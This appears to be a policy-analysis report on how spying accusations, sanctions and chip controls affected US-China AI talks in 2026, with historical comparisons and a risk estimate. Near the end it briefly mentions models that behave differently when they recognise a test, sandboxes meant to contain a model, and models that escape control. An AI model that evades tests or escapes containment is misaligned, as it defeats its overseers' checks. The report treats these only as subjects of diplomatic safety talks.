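If China had refused to attend the summit or the United States had canceled it, both countries would have put much more than an AI meeting at risk. At the summit, Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by two months and put the Board of Trade into operation. They also worked on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods in each direction and agreed to prepare a memorandum on military crisis communications.

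Mao's reply fits this explanation because she judged American conduct by what the two presidents had agreed. The May and September summits fit it too, since each followed an official accusation and still produced progress on AI talks. The trade negotiations of 2018 and 2019 had continued despite hacking charges for similar reasons.

The presidents' backing does not always protect diplomacy, as the 2023 balloon incident showed. That incident forced an immediate decision, but Washington had time to decide how much distillation should affect the summit, because it happened out of sight, through ordinary online accounts, and the first company complaints were seven months old by September.

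The leaders' interest also does not fully explain why AI was part of the agreement, since they could have protected the truce by dropping the subject. Both governments wanted to talk about AI. The Americans wanted a way to handle incidents, and the Chinese wanted to be treated as an equal in governing the technology. This shared interest, the stakes of the summit and the lack of penalties explain the September result better than leverage does.

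The result is weaker evidence of whether an established AI dialogue could survive such a dispute. By 8 September the two governments had agreed to hold talks but had not held any. Beijing could have delayed the first round, but it had no regular meetings to suspend.

### Companies instead of officers

Naming companies probably made the advisory easier for Beijing to tolerate. The 2014 indictment had accused serving officers of crimes committed on duty, so China's government could not answer without defending its own army. In 2026 the government could present the dispute as one about business practices, and it could make a concession by restraining a company without admitting anything about the state. Chinese officials' openness in Chengdu depended on this separation between companies and the state.

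The separation was incomplete. Beijing treated the advisory as an attack on China's technological development, and the Commerce Ministry spoke for the whole industry. Beijing's anger over the Huawei arrest in 2018 had shown how strongly it may react when Washington acts against a Chinese company. By contrast, the charges against Chinese army officers over the Equifax hack did not delay the trade deal.

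These comparisons suggest that whom Washington targeted mattered less than what it did to them. The 2026 case cannot show whether this is right, because the advisory differed from the 2014 indictment in too many ways. It named companies, brought no charges and concerned a technique with many lawful uses. Companies are also easier to punish than officers in China because they need chips, foreign customers and access to online services, all of which American sanctions can restrict.

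## Sanctions, chip rules and the Nvidia affair after the AI Dialogue was founded

Washington had accused Chinese companies of copying AI models but had not punished them for it. On 19 October 2026, less than four weeks after the White House announced the AI Dialogue, Washington imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over AI secrets stolen by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Of the proven cases, his comes closest to a theft of weights from a frontier AI laboratory. In November, a spying allegation shook the chipmaker Nvidia, and Washington issued a new rule on AI chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

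### The Ding case

Ding worked for Google while secretly working with two companies based in China. He stole documents about the chips behind Google's AI and the systems that let large numbers of them work together. The documents did not include model weights, so a company that obtained the documents would still have to build a data centre and train its own model.

Prosecutors charged Ding in 2024. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to the Associated Press. A judge later dismissed the economic espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

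The dismissal matters more for diplomacy than the length of the sentence. Under American law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Ordinary trade secret theft requires only that someone other than the owner stands to gain. Unless the appeal succeeds, the case proves that an insider stole AI secrets from Google, but not that he did it for the Chinese state.

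Some news accounts did not make this distinction. *美国以窃取商业秘密为由制裁五实体* (2026), an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, relied on a VOA report and mentioned the espionage conviction but not its dismissal.

### The October sanctions

The State Department imposed the sanctions on five Chinese entities. One was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a start-up Ding had founded. According to the department, he had advertised his experience at Google and claimed his company could replicate Google's AI infrastructure. Another was MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. The other three were linked to MiraclePlus.

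Lianhe Zaobao identifies the legal basis as the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers significant thefts of American trade secrets since 5 January 2023. The act applies both to the thieves and to foreign companies that knowingly benefited. It does not require a link to a foreign government, so the judge's dismissal of the espionage counts did not prevent its use.

In 2014 prosecutors charged only the alleged hackers, but this time Washington punished alleged beneficiaries, including an investor. The targets were still minor. None was a leading developer of AI models or one of the six companies in the September distillation advisory.

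China's Commerce Ministry replied on 20 October. It called the sanctions "egregious", denied that China's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen trade secrets and threatened unspecified "necessary measures" unless Washington corrected its mistake.

The ministry was also angry about a new US order. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) says the order required civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and services, while Lianhe Zaobao describes it more narrowly, as a ban on DeepSeek. The ministry called the order discriminatory and accused Washington of ignoring the consensus between the two presidents. In Lianhe Zaobao's account, the ministry did not make that accusation about the trade-secret sanctions.

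In the same reply, the ministry said it hoped the United States would "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Xinhua. It said this even though Washington had now taken, on a small scale, the kind of action the ministry had warned against before the summit. By early December, no Chinese countermeasure explicitly tied to these sanctions was publicly known.

The trade channel stayed open too. On 6 November He Lifeng spoke by video with Bessent and Greer. According to Xinhua's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026), he expressed "solemn concern" about recent American restrictions, and the two sides agreed to keep using their consultation mechanism. Xinhua did not specify the restrictions.

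Four days later, Bessent told an audience in New York that the AI Dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Three weeks after the sanctions, Washington was therefore still offering to discuss model testing, a subject it had good reason to withdraw if it feared theft.

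### The Nvidia allegations

In November, press reports alleged that an associate of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese agent. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. The US government is investigating whether she smuggled chips, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting restricted chips to China. Neither allegation has been proven.

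Huang resigned that month. Trump then lobbied Nvidia to take him back, and the company reinstated him on 23 November. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he had had no idea she might be a spy and did not believe Nvidia had knowingly sold chips that others diverted, according to City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026). But Anews quoted him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

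The affair differs from the earlier spying disputes in that China allegedly gained hardware it could not legally buy, whereas Ding took information. Washington is also not publicly known to have accused a Chinese agency of directing the woman, so Beijing had no formal charge to answer.

Much of the political anger was directed at Americans. Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for not putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, and senators from both parties told Huang they did not believe him. By 24 November Washington had blacklisted Megaspeed and other companies in Southeast Asia, one of them linked to Alibaba, according to a headline in Caixin. Trump defended Huang. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reported that Trump also acknowledged that the United States spies on China, perhaps more than China spies on the United States, a view that would give him little reason to break off talks over one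 alleged agent.

### The chip rule of 16 November

American export controls had mainly limited which chips could be shipped to Chinese companies. A Chinese company could still train its models by renting computing power from a data centre in a third country, without importing any chips.

The Commerce Department moved to close the gap with an interim final rule on 16 November. NDTV Profit describes its main provisions:

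| Subject | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil | Additional licences for advanced chips, because Washington sees a higher risk of diversion |
| Overseas data centres serving Chinese companies | A licence for suppliers who know that their chips will provide significant computing power to such customers |
| Data centres already offering this service | Approval within 90 days of the rule's effective date |
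| Exemptions | Some recommendation systems for shops and social media; qualifying shipments to American-owned companies in the five countries, which must be reported |

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times. The rule therefore threatened far more of China's AI industry than the October sanctions did, although its effect will depend on how strictly Washington enforces it. Chinese companies are already adjusting. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next flagship model on its own chips, according to Anews.

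The Commerce Department issued the rule, but Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI Dialogue, so his Chinese counterpart would be discussing AI safety with an official whose department had just helped restrict China's access to AI chips.

On 17 November Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of economic coercion and abuse of export controls, and said China would take "necessary steps" to protect its interests. The Commerce Ministry went further, saying the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders and warning of countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Hindustan Times reads "understandings" as a veiled reference to the trade truce. If that is right, the ministry was suggesting that Beijing might no longer feel bound by its side of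 the truce.

A week later, on 24 November, China's Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). These materials are used in products from semiconductors to military equipment, and China makes 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse after 27 November, without announcing any new restriction, but it chose to extend it to 27 January.

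Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said that Beijing was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, but that Beijing might still act. Xi also had domestic reasons to avoid a fight, with a party congress due in 2027 and purges continuing at the top of the party.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi spoke of building on progress and managing differences. Trump told him that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem", according to The Straits Times.

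Bessent said on CNBC the next day that the spying allegations around Huang had not come up in the meeting, and Trump said he had not raised them. If both are right, the affair did not directly harm the summit, but the leaders did nothing to settle it. No Chinese account of this point is known.

In the same interview, Bessent said Trump and Xi had an understanding on military AI that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He called it one of the major achievements of Trump's trip.

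VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese account's general wording on human control applies to civilian systems as much as to weapons. The Czech site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, pointed out that the account names no limits on military systems, and asked what would count as human involvement. Bessent's words could mean that a commander approves an operation as a whole or that a commander must confirm each strike.

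The agreement that Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding as covering every major military operation, but statements by American officials are the only public evidence for it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

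The Chinese army may not want precise limits. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He thought that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations.

Trump's wider position on AI regulation was unclear. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations for AI, according to Mint, but at the summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The statements are compatible if he meant national rules in the interview, but they still leave little room for the binding international commitments that an AI dialogue might eventually produce.

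Other contacts continued that week. From 18 to 20 November, Chinese and US military officers met in Shanghai to discuss safety at sea and in the air and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

### The round due on 27 November

It is not publicly known whether the AI Dialogue then met as planned. The September agreement called for a round in November. Only 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, is known to have given a specific day. It reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November and that officials were settling the agenda and who would attend in person and online. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing for Caixin, still gave only the month.

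Searches of English- and Chinese-language news on 4 December, a week after the round was due, found no report that it had taken place or that either side had postponed or cancelled it.

The Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian expected the United States and China to discuss risk grades, reporting deadlines and what should happen if one side failed to report an incident. Its examples of incidents were models that go out of control or escape, according to 华尔街见闻. It did not list theft, distillation or chip controls among the topics.

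The officials may have met without announcing it, but that would be unusual. Both governments published accounts within a day or so of the Geneva meeting in May 2024, and China announced the September 2026 session within four days. It is also plausible that officials delayed the round for practical reasons. The planned date, 27 November, was the Friday after Thanksgiving, when many American officials are on leave. Trump and Xi were also due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, and officials could have moved the round closer to that meeting.

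It is also possible that Beijing held the round back because of the chip rule. If so, it had at least two chances to say so. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry listed its grievances against Washington at length, and on 4 December Guo condemned a "technological iron curtain" of export controls. Neither statement, as reported, announced a halt to the AI talks. For now, a missed round would count as a postponement at most, and no public information links a missed round to a spying allegation.

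### Separating the spying allegations from the chip controls

Beijing's replies in these weeks differed with the subject of the dispute.

| American step or allegation | Chinese reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions over the Ding case, 19 October | Opposition and a threat of "necessary measures" | Trade call on 6 November |
| Order against Chinese AI in civilian agencies, October | Accusation that Washington ignored the presidents' consensus; similar threat | The same trade call |
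| Nvidia allegations, November | No formal American charge to answer | Summit on 19 November, where the leaders did not raise them, according to Bessent |
| Chip rule, 16 November | Accusation that it violated the leaders' understandings; threat of countermeasures | Summit three days later; minerals ban still suspended |

Beijing's threats were worded much alike, but it was harsher about the chip rule, which it said violated what the presidents had agreed. It made a similar complaint about the order against Chinese AI. Both measures cut Chinese companies off from computing power or customers, while the Ding sanctions affected five entities of little importance to the industry. Economic cost explains Beijing's harsher response to the two measures better than the accusation of theft does.

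The ministry's statement of 1 December shows the same order of priorities. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, the ministry described the chip rules as an attempt to suppress China's AI development and, as a separate grievance, said that the sanctions over trade secrets had no factual basis. Guo, who spoke of the "iron curtain" only hours after Huang's testimony, also complained about export controls.

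Chip controls have also led to Chinese action before. In December 2024, Beijing imposed the minerals ban in retaliation for an earlier tightening of American chip rules, whereas it had only denied the Salt Typhoon accusations that autumn. In November 2026, Beijing had not yet acted on its threat over chips, so this time its responses to chip controls and espionage accusations differed in what it said.

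The AI Dialogue had some protection from the chip dispute. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent left chip export controls out of his September proposal for the incident channel. Beijing could protest about chips in the trade talks, as it had done over other restrictions on 6 November, without disrupting the AI talks. This protection is weak, though, because He and Bessent lead both sets of talks.

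The spying allegations may have helped to bring about the chip rule, so the two disputes cannot be completely separated. Washington introduced the rule after the reports about Huang's associate, and Hindustan Times says that those reports and the Republican losses in the midterm elections strengthened calls for tougher measures. The licences for Singapore and four other countries address the kind of diversion that investigators suspect at Megaspeed. But the restrictions on rented computing power address a practice that had been legal and did not require espionage. Officials had probably been working on such a detailed rule before the scandal broke, so the allegations may have affected its timing more than its content.

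## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Between June 2013 and October 2026, at least twelve spying accusations became public while the two governments had a meeting planned or agreed. China suspended a dialogue after only one of them, the May 2014 indictments, and Washington postponed a visit after the February 2023 balloon incident. Most of the other meetings went ahead, and several ended in new agreements.

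The table leaves out disputes that had no meeting to disrupt, such as the Equifax charges of February 2020. The value of each dialogue is an estimate based on what the two governments were asking for at the time.

| Dispute | Form of publicity and who was named | Dialogue exposed and its level | Value | Nearest summit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013, Snowden papers | Press leak about the NSA | Cyber Working Group, senior diplomats | US high, China low | Days later | First meeting held on schedule |
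| May 2014, Unit 61398 | Indictment of five army officers | Cyber Working Group, senior diplomats | US high, China low | Six months later | China suspended the group |
| Summer 2015, personnel records and trade secrets | Unnamed officials blamed China; leak of planned sanctions on companies | Annual strategic and economic talks, ministers; Xi's state visit | High to both | Under four weeks after the sanctions leak | Both held; pledge on commercial theft and a new dialogue |
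| December 2018, APT10 | Indictment of two hackers linked to state security | Trade talks, ministers | High to both | Nineteen days earlier | Talks continued |
| July 2020, Houston consulate | Indictment of two hackers; closure of a consulate | Phase One review, ministers | High to both | None close | Little more than a week late; Trump cited the coronavirus |
| February 2023, balloon | Pentagon statement blaming China | Blinken's visit, cabinet | High to both | Eleven weeks earlier | Washington postponed it by nineteen weeks |
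| July 2023, email hack | Microsoft report on a China-based group | Raimondo's visit, cabinet | High to both | Four months later | Visit held; four new contacts |
| March 2024, APT31 | Indictment of seven hackers, with sanctions | Geneva AI talks, below ministers | Moderate to both | Four months earlier | First round held |
| November 2024, telephone hacks | FBI and CISA statement blaming China | Lima summit; second round of AI talks, undated | Summit high, AI talks moderate | Three days later | Summit held; AI talks later lapsed for other reasons |
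| October 2025, time service | Chinese ministry's statement blaming the NSA | Trade talks, ministers | High to both | Eleven days later | Trade truce |
| September 2026, distillation | Advisory naming six companies | Planned AI talks, ministers | High to both | Sixteen days later | AI Dialogue founded |
| October 2026, Google's AI secrets | Sanctions on five Chinese entities | AI Dialogue, ministers | High to both | One month later | No halt announced; November round unconfirmed |

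### Does naming state officers provoke a suspension?

The 2014 case is the only one in the table in which the United States charged serving officers and China suspended a dialogue. But those charges were also the first of their kind, and the dialogue was worth little to China, so this one case is not enough to determine which of these factors mattered most.

The events of October 2018 fit this explanation worst. Belgium extradited Xu Yanjun, a senior officer of China's Ministry of State Security, to the United States on charges of stealing aviation secrets. Later that month, US prosecutors charged two more of the ministry's officers over the theft of aircraft engine designs, according to *Persistent Enforcement*, a study of American charges against foreign hackers (Hinck and Maurer, 2020). Holding an intelligence officer in an American jail is more serious than charging five soldiers who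 will never leave China. Yet less than five weeks after the second set of charges, Trump and Xi agreed on their trade truce in Buenos Aires. Beijing had no trade round to cancel in October, because it had already called one off over tariffs, but it could have refused the truce.

The Equifax charges fit the same pattern, since they named four soldiers and the trade deal still took effect four days later. By then such charges were familiar, and they had targeted only lower-ranking people. Hinck and Maurer found that none of the cases they studied named a high-ranking official, either because prosecutors lacked the evidence or because Washington wanted to limit the damage. It is therefore unknown how Beijing would respond to charges against a minister or a top general.

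### Are dialogues on the disputed subject the first to go?

This explanation also rests mainly on the 2014 case, when Beijing responded to a hacking charge by stopping talks on hacking but not military or economic talks. The distillation dispute of September 2026 fits the explanation least well. American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying AI models, and within three weeks the two governments had set up a dialogue on AI.

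Two earlier cases also count against it. The Cyber Working Group held its first meeting on schedule in July 2013, a month after the Snowden disclosures. The trade talks of early 2019 went ahead despite the APT10 charges and had cyber theft on their agenda, although it was only one of several subjects.

A better version of the explanation is that a dialogue on the disputed subject is in danger when the accused government gets little from it. Beijing gained little from talks in which Washington mainly complained about Chinese hacking. It has more to gain from the AI Dialogue, which Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called an "important pathway" for AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent's list of possible subjects included two dangers that China also faces, AI agents that nobody can control and the spread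 of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

### Does the leaders' personal investment protect talks?

Seven of the twelve disputes fell within about a month of a meeting between the presidents. None of the seven led to a known suspension or postponement, leaving aside the later lapse of the AI talks. All three interruptions in the table (the 2014 suspension, the short delay of 2020 and the postponed visit of 2023) occurred in the other five cases. If the three interruptions were spread at random over the twelve cases, the chance of all three falling in those five would be about 1 in 22.

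That figure makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The one-month limit fits these particular cases, and with a twelve-week limit the balloon case would also count as close to a summit. One of the seven outcomes is also still unknown, because nobody has confirmed whether the AI Dialogue met in November 2026.

The balloon incident fits least well with the pattern of presidential support protecting talks. Biden and Xi had personally agreed on Blinken's trip, but Washington still postponed it within about a day. Such support protects talks only while the presidents can back them publicly without too much political damage.

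The presidents' personal investment in the talks is also hard to separate from the other things at stake. The AI Dialogue was one part of an eight-point package that included tariff cuts and a trade council, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* A government that walked out of the AI talks might put the rest of the package at risk, which would discourage both sides from leaving even if the presidents disliked each other.

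### Do credible threats produce the agreements?

The day after the 2014 indictment, a commentator on Lawfare described it as a calculated escalation that could work only if Washington kept up its resolve. China's response to the sanctions threat leaked in August 2015 fits that view. Beijing had refused cyber talks for fifteen months, but it sent a Politburo member to Washington within two weeks of the leak.

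Raimondo's visit in August 2023 is the worst fit for the pattern of agreements following threats. The two governments agreed on four new forms of contact even though Washington had threatened no specific penalty over the email hack. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons also came without a threat.

But these agreements required much less than the one in 2015. Governments often agree to talk or to restate existing policy because both want to, but accepting a limit on disputed conduct is harder. Beijing accepted such limits twice in these cases, in the 2015 pledge on commercial theft and in the trade-secret rules of the Phase One deal. Both times it faced an economic penalty, first sanctions and then tariffs.

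A threat may therefore be necessary for that kind of concession, but it isn't sufficient. Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation in July 2026, but by early December Beijing had made no public commitment on the practice.

### The dialogues China halted over Taiwan

Beijing has been much more willing to stop talks because of disputes over Taiwan than because of spying. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited the island, it announced eight measures (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). It cancelled talks between military commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on military safety at sea. It suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants.

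Beijing tends to retaliate in the same field as the grievance, which describes its conduct over hacking and tariffs fairly well. But it retaliates in other fields when it considers the grievance serious enough, as it did over Taiwan, where most of the subjects it chose were unrelated to the dispute. It probably chose climate and drug cooperation because they mattered to Washington.

In July 2024 Beijing also put off arms-control talks. The Foreign Ministry said that repeated American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, says the statement confirmed that China had rejected an American offer to follow up the talks of November 2023. Beijing had already avoided setting a date for months, so the arms sales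 may have been a convenient reason to refuse.

A proper comparison of rates would also count the Taiwan disputes after which Beijing kept talking. Washington regularly sells arms to Taiwan, and most sales do not end a dialogue. Blinken's June 2023 visit went ahead two months after Taiwan's president met the speaker of the US House.

The Taiwan cases show that Beijing is not generally reluctant to suspend talks or to say why, so its restraint after most spying accusations must have had other causes. They also show that a suspension can be temporary. At Woodside in November 2023, fifteen months after Pelosi's visit, the two presidents agreed to resume military communication and anti-drug cooperation, whereas the Cyber Working Group never resumed.

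### Research on public accusations

Most research in this field is about whether accusations reduce hacking or create rules against it. The effect of accusations on talks is a side issue, so the findings help only indirectly.

Goldsmith and Williams (2018) make the sharpest criticism in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*. They compared the public record with the aims American officials had given for the charges and called the result "a magnificent failure". They argued that losing the ability to travel to the United States is a small penalty for a hacker whose government gains commercial secrets worth billions. Several of the crimes charged in 2017 and 2018 took place after Xi's 2015 pledge. They also thought that publicising a theft without punishing it suggests to other governments that the United States is defenceless. But they conceded that tariffs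 or secret cyber operations might be having effects that outsiders could not see.

A Justice Department official replied that publicity was only part of a wider effort, according to FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019). Bund (2020), in *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, compared the 2014 and 2020 indictments of army officers and concluded that Washington was now pursuing several separate aims with audiences beyond China's leaders. If so, Beijing's failure to change course does not prove that the charges failed. Williams was unconvinced, and in Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* he called the charges, taken alone, a "hopelessly anemic" response to such a large theft of personal data.

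Hinck and Maurer examined, country by country, 24 sets of American charges against 93 people from China, Russia, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Seven of the sets concerned China. Police had arrested only 6 percent of the accused. They think the May 2014 army indictment helped bring about the 2015 agreement, but that the threat of more charges could not make China keep it. They also cite later reporting that Chinese officials took the case of Su Bin more seriously than the army indictment. Canadian police arrested Su, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers steal data on American aircraft, in June 2014. This weakens the argument that the publicity of May 2014 alone produced the agreement.

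Their study has no comparison group of similar hacks that Washington answered privately, so it can describe what followed the charges but not what would have happened without them. They recommend treating charges like police work against organised crime, as a constant effort to limit the damage rather than end it.

*Beyond Naming and Shaming* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2020) is about why accused governments so seldom back down. Shaming works best when both sides already accept the rule. For example, a government accused of torture usually denies the facts rather than defending torture. In cyberspace, governments often disagree about the rule itself, so an accusation can be a way to propose a new one, which others may accept, reject or change. The American campaign of 2013 to 2015 against commercial theft fits this description well. The distillation dispute may be at an earlier stage of the same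 process, since Beijing defends the technique and Washington accepts some uses of it.

The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr, reviewing their article for the online journal Jotwell, accepted most of this but warned that if accusations help make international rules, false ones could distort them. Eichensehr (2020) proposed a legal duty to publish enough evidence for others to check an accusation, an idea that the United States and three European governments were resisting. EU Cyber Direct's more recent *Striking the Right Balance* calls instead for "reasonable transparency", which would leave governments more room to protect their sources.

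Either standard would make accusations more believable but could also make them harder to set aside. In December 2015 the cybercrime dialogue proceeded despite the theft of the personnel records, partly because Washington had published no evidence and Beijing could offer its own account of the theft.

*Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, by Egloff and Smeets, is the work most closely related to the fate of dialogues. It advises governments to weigh their intelligence sources, the severity of the attack, the diplomatic situation and the steps they could take afterwards. Its main example is the Dutch government, which caught four Russian officers trying to hack the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague in April 2018. The government waited until October to announce this and used the time to win allied support. Because this is a single success, it illustrates the advice but cannot test it.

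Egloff and Smeets also write that an accusation can either build leverage for diplomatic talks or spoil them. Their example of leverage is the 2014 indictment, which in their view sped up cyber security discussions before a presidential summit. The dates do not support this, since Beijing refused cyber talks until Washington threatened sanctions in 2015.

### When planned talks soften the accusation

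Talks also affect accusations. Officials who want a meeting to succeed may delay a charge, avoid implicating the state, or drop the penalty.

The US Justice Department alone decides whether to bring charges, but a small group from the White House and the State, Treasury and Commerce departments may discuss when to publish them, according to Hinck and Maurer. Their list of cases gives the date prosecutors filed each set of charges and the date the public learned of it, and the gap sometimes suggests that the timing was deliberate.

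Prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, on 13 September 2017 but did not publish the charges until 27 November. During those ten weeks the Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue held its only meeting and Trump visited Beijing. The published charges did not mention the Chinese state, although security researchers had linked the firm to the Ministry of State Security.

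The delay may have an innocent explanation. Goldsmith and Williams report that the department revealed the charges after asking Beijing for help and receiving "no meaningful response". The department may have waited because it was trying to use the cooperation that the two governments had promised each other in 2015.

The evidence is stronger for the disputes over APT10 in 2018 and the telephone hacks in 2025, in which officials reportedly dropped a penalty to protect trade talks. In the APT10 case, the Justice Department had pushed for sanctions on several Chinese firms, according to press reports cited by Hinck and Maurer. The accounts of both cases come from unnamed officials.

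Trump stated the reasoning openly on 16 November 2026, three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen. Asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He had reportedly put off tougher limits on chips. Yet his Commerce Department issued its new chip rule on the day he made the remark, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. The distillation advisory also came out shortly before a summit, so the restraint is far from consistent.

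This makes the table look more reassuring than it should, because the accusations most likely to end talks may be missing from it. A company or newspaper can publish an accusation without considering the diplomatic calendar. Egloff and Smeets point out that several organisations often track the same hackers, so a government cannot count on choosing when the disclosure happens.

### An estimate for the next case

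China suspended a dialogue in one of the twelve cases, or about 8 percent. With so few cases, that share is a poor forecast. Without the 2014 suspension, the same calculation would give a risk of zero.

Laplace's rule avoids this problem. If something has happened *k* times in *n* comparable cases, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is the same as adding one imaginary suspension and one imaginary survival to the record. The rule follows from assuming that, before anyone looked at the cases, every rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely.

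For the twelve cases the rule gives (1 + 1)/(12 + 2), or about 14 percent. Under the same assumption there is a 90 percent chance that the underlying rate lies between 3 and 32 percent. The estimate also depends heavily on which cases count:

| Cases counted | Interruptions | Share | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve, Chinese suspensions only | 1 of 12 | 8% | 2/14 = 14% |
| All twelve, including the visit Washington postponed in 2023 | 2 of 12 | 17% | 3/14 = 21% |
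| American indictments or sanctions only | 1 of 5 | 20% | 2/7 = 29% |
| Dialogues mainly about the disputed subject | 1 of 4 | 25% | 2/6 = 33% |

The last group consists of the two Cyber Working Group cases and the two AI cases of autumn 2026. These cases most resemble a future dispute over stolen AI, but there are only four of them, so one different outcome would change the estimate by about 17 percentage points.

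Adding quieter disputes would lower the figures. Yellen's call with He Lifeng in January 2025 went ahead after the Treasury hack, and trade talks in Madrid followed the thirteen-country statement of August 2025. Including these two lowers the estimate for all cases to 2/16, or 12.5 percent. There is no fixed rule for when a disclosure is too minor to count.

The cases are also neither independent nor alike, though the rule treats them as both. Three of the twelve fall between October 2025 and October 2026, when the same two presidents were negotiating or protecting the same trade truce. Beijing had also grown used to American charges by then. These three cases are weaker evidence than three spread across different governments would be.

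No case in the table has the most worrying combination, which is formal charges against state officers while a dialogue that both governments valued had a meeting planned. In 2014 Washington charged officers, but the dialogue mattered little to Beijing. In the later cases the talks mattered more, but the accusations were milder.

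## What a public theft of frontier model weights would do to the AI talks

The theft of weights from a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) could produce that combination of formal charges and a valued dialogue.

The case is hypothetical. By early December 2026, no government or AI developer had publicly confirmed that a state had taken frontier model weights. The September distillation advisory concerned models' answers, and Linwei Ding took documents about Google's chips and computer systems. But in September, Google's Threat Intelligence Group listed weights among high-value targets for espionage, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

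The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and a developer that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

### What would be new

Stolen model weights could not be recovered, but neither could the fingerprints and health histories that hackers took from the US government in 2015. Those records were useful only to people who read them, whereas a stolen model can do work for its new owner, such as writing programs or looking for weak points in networks. When hackers used Claude for spying in 2025, Anthropic closed their accounts, but it could not have shut down a copy running on Chinese computers.

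The weights might also be worth more than anything stolen in the earlier cases. American developers have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026), and a model's weights contain much of what that money bought.

The stolen weights would lose value quickly, though, because Chinese models have been catching up. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the top Chinese models trailed American ones on benchmarks, or standard tests, by about 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September. But small differences in scores can hide larger ones in difficult work, and thieves would probably prefer an unreleased model. Whoever held the copy would still need enough advanced chips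 to run it widely, and the American rule of November 2026 is meant to make those chips harder to get.

Unlike trade talks, AI safety talks may require the two sides to share technical information. Negotiators could discuss tariffs after the APT10 charges without revealing anything useful to hackers. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wants the AI talks to cover how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes (isolated computer environments for testing) that really contain a model. After a theft, American officials might fear that explaining their sandboxes would expose weaknesses in them, or that describing their test methods would help the thieves adapt the stolen model.

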